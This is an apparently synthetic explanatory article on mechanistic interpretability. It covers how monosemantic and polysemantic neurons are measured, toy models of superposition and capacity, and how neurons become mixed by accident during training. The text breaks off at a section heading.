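# Training networks to be monosemantic, and whether polysemanticity is eliminated or relocated

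## What is a monosemantic neuron, and how is it measured?

A neuron, or unit of a neural network, is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing over its whole range of activation, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In a small language model trained at Anthropic, for example, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). The distinction matters in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs from what happens inside it. If a neuron responded only to Korean text, a researcher could treat its activity as a sign of Korean and follow what later layers do with that information, whereas activity in the mixed neuron could mean any of four things.

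Since 2022 researchers have tried to prevent this mixing of features during training. They have changed the function that computes a neuron's output, the values from which training starts, the number of neurons that may fire at once and the number of connections between them. Some of these changes produce neurons that look much closer to monosemantic. Showing that the whole network has stopped mixing features is harder, because the mixing may continue in a part nobody inspected.

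### Neurons, features and axes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers for each one. This vector is the *residual stream*: every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. An *MLP layer* works on each token's vector separately, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its output as

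W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the token's vector. The matrix W₁ and the offsets b₁ turn it into a list of numbers, usually much longer than h. The nonlinear function σ acts on each number separately, and W₂ and b₂ turn the result back into a vector of the original length. ReLU, a common choice of σ, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A *neuron* is one position in the list σ acts on, and its activation is the output of σ at that position. *Activation sparsity* means that few neurons are active on any one input. Many transformers also apply *layer normalization*, which subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a fixed size, so halving the input doesn't change the output.

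A neuron differs from an arbitrary coordinate because a nonlinearity acts on it. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this matters. If only linear operations surround a vector, as with word embeddings, one can multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and build the inverse of M into the next operation. Every coordinate changes but the network's output stays the same, so nothing ties a meaning to any particular coordinate. ReLU prevents this because it cuts off each coordinate at zero separately and would compute something else on rotated axes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*, which gives features a reason to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee that they will. The residual stream has no privileged basis, and therefore no neurons in this sense.

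A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". What counts as one feature depends partly on the analyst. When Bricken and colleagues decomposed their model into 512 features, one covered text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. When they allowed 4,096 features, three covered that text between them. A neuron that fired on all base64 text would therefore represent one feature in the first decomposition and three closely related ones in the second.

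Deciding which inputs are "unrelated" also takes judgment. Elhage and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars, but not if it responds to both the sign outside a grocery store and the shelves inside. They admit they cannot rule out that paws and cars share some deep property. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does not give formal definitions because whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely one divides meanings.

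### An observation and one hypothesis about its cause

*Superposition* is a hypothesis that may explain the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, as directions that are not all at right angles to one another. This causes *interference*, the error that one feature adds to the reading of another when their directions overlap.

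Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons. If the features lie along the two axes, each neuron carries one of them. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. However, the directions are still at right angles, there are no more features than dimensions, and rotating back recovers both features.

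Barez and colleagues say that superposition implies polysemanticity. Within a single layer of neurons, this holds for unrelated features, because two directions can overlap only if at least one neuron takes part in both. But superposition in one part of a network does not imply polysemanticity in another. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) squeezed 512 artificial features into an input vector of 64 numbers, so the features had to overlap there, and then trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them. In one of the resulting networks, 503 of the 512 features each had one monosemantic neuron to themselves, and a small group of other neurons was polysemantic. Monosemantic neurons in a layer are therefore little evidence about whether the layer's input is in superposition.

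### Two routes to clean units

Researchers can train a network so that its neurons are monosemantic, or train it normally and decompose its activations afterwards. The usual tool for decomposition is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose the activations of their model's 512-neuron MLP layer into 4,096 directions, most of them far easier to interpret than the neurons.

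Training for clean neurons attracted researchers because it might make this extra step unnecessary. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be easier to avoid during training than to deal with later, and they pointed out that the people who reverse-engineer these networks also get to design them. A decomposition is never complete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the output of their autoencoder, the increase in the model's loss (its prediction error) was 21% of the increase from silencing the layer altogether. A network's own neurons are also part of its computation by construction, whereas Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, note that nobody can tell whether an autoencoder's directions are real units of that computation or artifacts of the method.

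Bricken and colleagues thought a monosemantic model would be useful for research even if it were too weak for practical use. They still gave up on training one after experiments with extreme activation sparsity, though others have since taken up the approach again. Comparing these attempts requires a measure of how monosemantic a neuron is, and each common measure misses something.

### Human judgment of the strongest activations

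Elhage and colleagues showed evaluators, who were some of the paper's authors, about 20 snippets of text on which a neuron fired heavily. The evaluator had one to two minutes to look for a common theme and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. For each of five model sizes, the evaluators judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a modified one, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from.

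Blinding protects the comparison from favoritism, but the snippets contain few examples of the supposed theme on which the neuron does not fire, so a neuron that fires on only some cases of a pattern looks like a detector for all of them. Evaluators also differ in strictness. One of the three accepted roughly 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted roughly 40%, apparently because that person was less willing to ignore small activations. People also find themes easily. According to Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

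Looking only at a neuron's top examples can also hide what is at the low end of its range. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose input, before the nonlinearity, is highest on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced" and lowest on "is" and "are". Its top examples show only the speech verbs. The omission matters little in this case because the model's nonlinearity, GELU, turns strongly negative inputs into values near zero and passes little of the difference on.

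A more serious gap is that the test misses weak positive activations. If a neuron activates at 10 on the word "apple" and between 1 and 2 on a hundred unrelated things, all 20 snippets will be about apples and the neuron will pass, even though most of its activations are unrelated to apples. Real units can show a similar gradient. Bricken and colleagues examined an autoencoder feature for Arabic script and found that 98% of the tokens that activated it above 5 were Arabic, compared with 25% of the tokens that barely activated it.

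Weak activations usually have weak effects, and in a one-layer model like theirs this holds almost exactly. But a later step such as layer normalization can amplify small activations, which Elhage and colleagues suspected was happening in their own modified models. The case for ignoring weak activations is weaker still when training aims to make strong activations monosemantic, because a network can meet that aim by keeping its mixed features at low activation.

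Anthropic later lost much of its confidence in the measure. In a note added to *Softmax Linear Units* after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they had hoped a neuron that is monosemantic when it fires strongly would tend to be monosemantic in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, at least when someone optimizes for strong activations to be monosemantic. They now consider the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments", which is what they had used it for. Results based on the measure still provide some information about a neuron's dominant feature.

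Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from evenly spaced levels of activation, from the weakest to the strongest. On these examples, the median neuron in their model scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it.

### The AutoInterp score

Human evaluators are slow, so many studies now use a language model instead. Korznikov and colleagues take 100 random neurons and have GPT-4o-mini write a description of each from the contexts that activate it most. The model is then given 20 new examples, 10 on which the neuron is active and 10 on which it is inactive, and sorts them using only the description. The AutoInterp score is the average share sorted correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the neurons of a small ordinary transformer in their study scored 0.565.

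The silent examples fix one fault of the human test, because a description that is too broad now loses points. But strong activations still count too much, because Korznikov and colleagues draw the active examples in proportion to activation strength. If a neuron fires at strength 9 on one feature in a tenth of its active cases and at strength 1 on miscellaneous text in the rest, each group supplies five of the ten active examples on average. A description of the strong feature alone would be right on those five and on all ten silent examples, and wrong on the other five. It would score 0.75, although it fits only a tenth of the neuron's firings. Bricken and colleagues are harsher about an older procedure that scored neurons on their strongest examples plus random text. For a unit that rarely fires, that test mostly checks whether the describer can tell large activations from zero.

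The score also measures whether a neuron is easy to describe, which is not quite the same as whether it has one meaning. A neuron that responds to unrelated things may score well if its description lists them all, as in "Korean text or HTTP requests", while a neuron with a single meaning that people have no word for may score badly. A high score also doesn't prove that training produced the unit. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A score is therefore most informative when compared with that of a similar network on the same test.

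### Single-neuron probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a specific property from a network's activations. In single-neuron probing, its only input is one neuron's activation, so it acts as a threshold above which the text is classified as, say, French. The method can use the neuron's full range of activations, and it counts an error both when the neuron fires without the property and when the property is present but the neuron doesn't fire.

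A test based on labelled examples can only check for properties that someone has labelled. A neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests will look monosemantic in a test that compares Korean novels with English ones, because the test set contains no HTTP requests. The test can also miss a monosemantic neuron if the property it responds to has no label. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of image models, scores neurons against the classes of an image collection and notes that these may be too coarse to detect a monosemantic neuron for a texture or part that occurs in many classes.

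A feature can be present even when its score is low. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which two features share one dimension, and the best linear probe recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance when the features are rare. A high score shows that the information is present but does not show whether the network uses it. Testing that requires changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues include this test in their definition of a polysemantic neuron.

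### The toy-model ratio

In artificial tasks researchers know every feature, because they made them, and can present each one alone at full strength. Jermyn and colleagues then compute, for each neuron,

r = (largest response to a single feature) / (sum of the positive responses to all features)

with a tiny constant in the denominator so that a neuron that never fires causes no division by zero. A neuron with responses (0.9, 0.1, 0) to three features has r = 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9. One with responses (0.5, 0.5, 0) has r = 0.5. A perfectly monosemantic neuron has r = 1. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if r exceeds 0.999, a threshold that they describe as arbitrary, and neither of the two examples passes.

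*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses a related ratio, the share of a neuron's squared activation that comes from the cluster of inputs it specializes in. Squaring gives more weight to the largest response. If each feature is a cluster of inputs, all clusters are the same size, and the neuron's response is constant within each cluster, the two measures compare as follows.

| Responses of the neuron | Largest response / sum | Share of squared activation |
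|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 to one feature, 0.01 to each of 511 others | 0.16 | 0.95 |

The last neuron would look perfectly monosemantic to a human evaluator shown its top 20 snippets. It looks nearly monosemantic by squared activation but very mixed by the plain ratio. All three results are valid, but they weigh weak responses differently, so a paper that reports only one can mislead. The average published in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* also covers only neurons that count as specialized, so the others do not lower it.

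The plain ratio gives a rare feature the same weight as a common one, and it tests features one at a time, whereas real inputs contain many at once. Its main limitation is that it needs a complete list of features, which doesn't exist for a language model trained on ordinary text. This measure is the most exact, but it can be used only in artificial setups.

### What would count as elimination

Suppose a training method yields neurons that score well on these measures. It has *eliminated* polysemanticity if each of those neurons responds to only one feature at every level of activation and the mixing of features has not moved elsewhere in the network. It has *relocated* polysemanticity if the mixing has moved from the neurons that the method constrained or the researchers inspected to another part of the network, such as a different layer or the residual stream. A neuron that responds to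 one feature at high activation but several at low activation fits neither description, because it is still polysemantic.

To tell whether polysemanticity was eliminated or relocated, one needs an ordinary network of similar ability for comparison. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer may well hold overlapping features too, so finding them there after the change doesn't show that they moved there unless there are more of them or the neurons used to carry them. The comparison can also reveal that a network became monosemantic by losing some features altogether. Those features won't appear elsewhere in the network, but its predictions should be worse wherever they mattered.

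Researchers can then apply the same measure before and after each operation near the constrained neurons, and delete whatever the clean description leaves out. If the loss barely changes, the leftover was unimportant. If the loss rises sharply, the network was using the leftover, and researchers can inspect it for mixed features. Finding them in one place is enough to establish relocation. A claim of elimination depends on finding none, and mixed features could still exist in places researchers did not search.

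## Why does limited room make networks mix features?

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If a network could improve its predictions by representing more than m features, training has to leave some of them out or let their directions overlap. It is hard to tell which happens in a language model, because nobody has a list of its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined.

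### A network that compresses and restores

The network receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into a hidden vector h of only m numbers, and tries to restore the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ below, is the direction that represents feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds an offset bᵢ and sets negative results to zero. Training minimizes the average of

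L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and an inactive one is 0. Features are *sparse* when p is small.

This setup reflects three assumptions that Elhage and colleagues make about real data: most features are rarely present (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King), there are far more useful features than neurons, and some features help more than others. For instance, an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart benefits a lot from a detector for floppy ears.

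Superposition pays in this network only because of the final ReLU. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the interference between them. In this linear network, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss, so training keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, when feature i alone is active at full strength, the second sum becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative dot product now adds nothing to the sum, because the ReLU turns the false reading into the correct value, zero. A negative offset can also remove small positive overlaps, although it lowers the readings of active features too.

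### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a hidden vector with a single number. With weights of +1 and −1 and offsets of zero, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is inactive, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The same holds when only the second is active. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, however, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The loss whenever both features are active is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. That square averages 1/6 for two independent values between 0 and 1, so the average loss on these inputs is 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which gives

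expected loss when sharing = p²/3

Alternatively, the network can give the whole dimension to the first feature and always predict the mean of the second, p/2. The first feature then has no error, and the error on the second is its variance, the mean of its square (p/3) minus the square of its mean (p²/4):

expected loss when dropping one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower average error than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the average error is about 0.003 with sharing, compared with 0.031 when a feature is dropped. A dropped feature causes an error whenever it occurs, but sharing causes one only when both features occur at once, which is much less common if both are rare. Without the ReLU, the same shared weights would give an average error of 2p/3, or 0.067 at p = 0.1, about twice the error from dropping a feature.

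The threshold of 4/7 is specific to this setup. Shi and colleagues analyze features that are either on or off. In that case, sharing gives a loss of 2p², and dropping one feature gives a loss of p if the network always predicts that it is absent, so sharing gives the lower loss below p = 1/2. If the network predicts the dropped feature's mean instead, the loss from dropping it is only p − p² and the threshold falls to 1/3.

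### When features are dropped, separated or superposed

Importance matters as well as sparsity. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. With the weights above, sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6, dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and dropping the first costs p/3 − p²/4. Comparing the three gives these boundaries:

| Importance of the second feature | Sharing is cheapest if p is below | Cheapest choice above that |
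|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | drop the second |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | drop the second |
| 1 | 0.57 | drop either |
| 2 | 0.44 | drop the first |
| 10 | 0.16 | drop the first |

A feature that matters little isn't worth the errors it would cause in an important one, unless the two almost never occur together.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training real networks. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of activation from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each point, discarding the one with the highest loss. The resulting *phase diagram* has three regions, in which the second feature is missing, has the dimension to itself, or shares it. In physics, a phase diagram shows at which temperature and pressure a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They got a similar map by calculating the loss for each of the three choices of weights. Since the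 best choice switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, they hoped that training could push a network fully into a region without superposition.

The boundaries between outcomes are less sharp when the weights may take any value. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the offsets. He found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another, and that common, important features can have a fourth outcome, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. The network then outputs the average of the two values for each feature. For equally important features, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dropping one feature and predicting its mean, but averaging needs no offset. Two features can therefore be mixed without being superposed in any useful sense, because the network can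 no longer recover their separate values.

Larger networks follow the same pattern. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, it represented only the two most important features if all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners of a regular pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, so ReLU alone no longer removes all the interference. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as sparsity increased.

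Which features share a dimension depends on whether they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features appear in groups, the networks tended to place those features at right angles, while features that never occurred together were more likely to interfere. If language models do the same, that would help explain why a polysemantic neuron so often responds to unrelated things, such as Korean text and HTTP requests.

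### Adding neurons

The results so far are about superposition, not polysemanticity, because this hidden vector has no privileged basis and therefore no neurons. Elhage and colleagues created neurons by also applying a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx).

The trick with opposite weights no longer works in one neuron, because the hidden ReLU would erase the second feature. Features can still share neurons if each one activates its own combination. Four neurons form six different pairs. If each of six on/off features activates one pair, every neuron responds to three features and is therefore polysemantic. To read a feature, the next layer adds up its two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. When only one feature is active, this gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the other five. If two features with no neuron in common occur together, all four neurons fire and all six features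 appear to be present, so the scheme works only for sparse features.

The trained networks had ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. These small networks were hard to optimize, so the results come from the network with the lowest loss among 1,000 trained at each level of sparsity. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, some neurons came to represent a few features and then more, and the features typically corresponded to sets of neurons. At intermediate levels of sparsity, the same network had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

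However, this network doesn't need its hidden ReLU, because it only has to copy its input. When the hidden layer had offsets, the network made them positive, so the neurons stayed above zero and behaved linearly. Without offsets, it produced a similar effect by averaging over many features, if it had enough of them. "Toy Models of Superposition" treats this as a serious weakness and repeats the test with a task that requires a nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of each feature. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the 40 neurons in the main experiment could handle only 20 of the 100 features separately. Again, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, and neurons mixed features once the features were sparse enough.

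In this second network, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, so their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature and their weak ones from a mixture. Such neurons pass a test based on their strongest activations, so limited room alone can produce polysemantic neurons that the test mistakes for monosemantic ones. The experiment also shows that a network can compute with superposed features as well as store them, although computing with them generally takes more neurons than storing them.

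### Dividing up a fixed amount of room

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat room as a budget that training divides among features. They define the *capacity* of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and a feature the network ignores has capacity 0. Two directions of equal length that point in opposite ways have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and the five corners of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that the measure is identical to one that Elhage and colleagues had called feature dimensionality.

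Rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so neurons can be polysemantic even if every represented feature has capacity 1.

The best division of the budget is one where a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. If it would help one of these features more than another, moving capacity from the second to the first would improve the network. A little more capacity may reduce the loss by more than this for features with capacity 1, which can't receive any more, and by less for features with capacity 0.

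Whether any features get a fraction of a dimension depends on how much each additional unit of capacity helps. If each unit given to a feature helps less than the last, it is better to spread capacity across features. If each unit helps more than the last, the best solution is to give some features a full dimension and others nothing, which rules out superposition.

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues use a network with D neurons that square their inputs. It has to compute the sum Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its expected loss is

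(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature's true contribution. The second measures interference, which occurs when overlapping directions add products such as x₁x₂ to the output that the target doesn't contain. The number k is the *kurtosis*, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it. A higher kurtosis gives more weight to the first sum, so it becomes worthwhile to accept some interference to represent more features.

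Returns diminish in this network only if k is above 3, the value for a bell curve. If k is 3 or less, the D most important features can take all the capacity. If k is above 3, a feature gets a full dimension when its importance exceeds a cutoff λ, gets nothing when its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1), and shares dimensions with other features when its importance is between the two. λ takes the value that makes the capacities add up to D. For a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, is uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6.

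One of their test cases has three neurons and six features. Five of the features have importance 1, and the importance of the sixth varies. At p = 0.1, k is 18, and their formulas imply that the network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below about 0.18 and gives it a full dimension above about 2.1. When k is 3, both limits equal 1, so the feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance passes 1.

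In both toy models, sharing requires sparse features and happens at intermediate importance. With six features in three dimensions, however, Scherlis and colleagues found that Elhage and colleagues' network could keep a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, whereas their own squaring network did not. Elhage and colleagues' network also tends to form many small groups of overlapping features, with no interference between groups, so on suitably rotated axes each neuron would mix only a few features. In the squaring network, all the sharing features form one large group, so neurons mix many of them however the axes are rotated. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that the choice of architecture could therefore control how polysemantic neurons become.

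### Does this explain polysemantic neurons in large models?

Both toy models start with a known list of features, represent each by a single direction, and have more features than dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues' formulas and most of Elhage and colleagues' experiments also assume features occur independently. The formulas describe the best possible network, which training may not find. The two papers show that limited room is enough to cause mixing under these conditions, but they cannot show how often it does so in a language model.

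Elhage and colleagues said in 2022 that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They thought superposition and the split between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons probably would, but were much less sure about the geometric arrangements. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

Some evidence from real models fits the hypothesis. In a 2025 study described by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argued that if a network packs far more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. They estimated that loss in open language models falls as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1. But they treated individual tokens as the features and checked for overlap only in the final part of the model, which turns vectors into predictions.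 They did not measure the intermediate layers, where the neurons are.

Sparse autoencoders offer weaker support for superposition than they may seem to. One can find more interpretable directions than a layer has neurons, but this number is not a direct count of superposed features, because researchers choose the number of directions in advance and some of them may be fragments of one feature, as with base64 text. To establish superposition in the sense Shi and colleagues use, researchers would have to know what the features are and show that their directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover their values accurately.

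Mixed neurons have other possible causes. Features may be rotated away from the neurons' axes, a possibility that Scherlis and colleagues mention and set aside. Mixing can also arise by accident during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The cause matters for prevention because adding neurons gives features more room but doesn't realign rotated features with the neurons.

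## Can neurons become mixed by accident, and can training avoid it?

A network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, describe how this can happen by chance. Training starts from random weights, so at first every neuron responds a little to every feature. For each feature, one neuron happens to respond the most. If training strengthens the largest response and weakens the others, that neuron ends up representing the feature, and no other neuron does. But the same neuron may also have started with the strongest response to an unrelated feature. It can then end up representing both features, such as dogs and airplanes, while other neurons represent nothing. They call this *incidental polysemanticity* because it results from the random start and the course of training,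 and isn't necessary for reaching a low loss.

### How a feature settles on one neuron

Their toy network resembles the one that compresses and restores a list of features, except that its hidden vector has at least as many numbers (m) as there are features (n). It has no offsets, so its output is x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx). Each training input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. The loss includes an *L1 penalty*, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢₖ is its weight on hidden number k, the total loss is

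L = Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ|]

The three terms are the error on the feature that is present, the false readings of absent features, and the penalty.

This hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so only the penalty gives it a privileged basis. A feature with the direction (1, 0) incurs a penalty of λ, but rotating it by 45 degrees changes its direction to about (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors features that align with the axes, so we can treat the hidden numbers as neurons.

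The penalty also determines which neuron a feature ends up on. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, the size of each nonzero weight changes during training at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²) |wᵢₖ| − λ

The growth in this formula is proportional to the weight's current size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons and λ is 0.012. The squared weights add up to 0.98, so the threshold is 0.012/0.02 = 0.6, and only the weight of 0.8 grows. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, so larger and larger weights shrink to zero until one is left. According to *Incidental polysemanticity*, this takes training time proportional to 1/λ, so a weaker penalty only delays the outcome.

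*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), the workshop version of the same work, reports that noise in the neurons, like an L1 penalty, can lead to incidental polysemanticity.

### Counting the collisions

Interference between features is weak at the start of training because random directions in a layer of 1,024 neurons have dot products of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03. Interference becomes important later, when each feature has only a few weights left and two features have their largest weight on the same neuron. The outcome then depends on the signs of those two weights.

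If the two weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and the features share no other neuron. Their dot product is 0.2, so interference shrinks the larger weight at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the smaller one at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Because the smaller weight shrinks faster, its feature usually has to move to another neuron. Sometimes both features lose the neuron.

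If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative and the output ReLU turns the false reading into zero. Training therefore doesn't separate the features, and the neuron ends up with a weight near +1 for one and near −1 for the other. The same arrangement saves room when two features have to share one dimension, but here it arises even though there are dimensions to spare.

The expected number of such neurons follows from a short calculation. Whichever neuron has the largest weight for one feature, the chance that it also has the largest weight for a given second feature is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so

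expected collisions = n(n − 1)/(2m) ≈ n²/(2m)

Half of the colliding pairs have opposite signs, which leaves about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formulas give these numbers:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

This count is approximate because it treats three features on one neuron as three collisions and assumes that the neuron with the largest initial weight always wins, which is only the most likely outcome. Lecomte and colleagues checked it by training networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, as predicted, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

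Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to prevent accidental mixing. For n features, a layer needs roughly n² neurons to make even one accidental collision unlikely, or 100 million neurons for 10,000 features. If lack of room were the only problem, n neurons would be enough.

The same number appears in a later analysis of sparse autoencoders. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that if an autoencoder has at least n² neurons for n features, then with high probability each feature starts with its own neuron that focuses on it alone. The proof uses this initial focus to show that training aligns the neuron almost perfectly with its feature. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. It also guarantees only one such neuron per feature, so the many remaining neurons could still be mixed.

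*Revenge of Monosemanticity* reaches a different result for another simplified network, whose inputs form clusters. It analyzes each neuron's early training as if the other neurons did not exist, an approximation it justifies by the small initial weights. A neuron that responds to several clusters can be in balance, but the balance is unstable, so a small disturbance can push the neuron away from it. From a random start, a neuron whose output is positively correlated with the target almost surely ends up specializing in one cluster.

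The two models differ in what training makes sparse. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, each feature ends up on one neuron, but a neuron can end up with several features. In the cluster model, each neuron ends up with one cluster, but chance can leave a cluster without a neuron. If 1,024 neurons each settled on one of 256 clusters at random, about 5 clusters (256 × e⁻⁴) would have no neuron. Random initialization alone therefore doesn't necessarily produce mixed neurons.

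### How much depends on the toy network

In Lecomte and colleagues' training data, two features never occur in the same example, so a shared neuron never causes an error. In the discussion below the report, one reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data either, but that the experiment would be worth doing.

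The pressure to separate rare features would be small. Two features that share a neuron and are each active 1% of the time have an expected loss of only about 0.00003, by the earlier formula p²/3. To separate them, training would have to grow a new weight from zero for one of them on another neuron, while the L1 penalty pushes that weight back down. Lecomte and colleagues expect that interference is usually too weak to revive such a weight. The reader's prediction could still hold for common features.

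A more serious limitation is that the two features share a neuron by using positive and negative activations, but a ReLU neuron in an MLP layer has no negative ones. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that if two features never occur in the same kind of text, later layers might use the surrounding text to determine which one activated the neuron. They also note that L1 penalties are uncommon in practice and are not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. It was an open question whether activation functions or layer normalization produce the same winner-take-all process.

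A polysemantic neuron does not by itself show that a network had too few neurons, because an unlucky initialization can also produce one. Lecomte and colleagues did not know whether one can distinguish the two causes by examining only the trained network.

Since accidental mixing depends on the path that training takes, a small change to that path might prevent it. The report proposes copying a polysemantic neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, then adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing to train. The copies might then drift apart until each represents one of the features. The report offers this only as an idea. Jermyn and colleagues had already changed the path of training in another way in 2022 and measured the effect.

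### Equal loss with very different neurons

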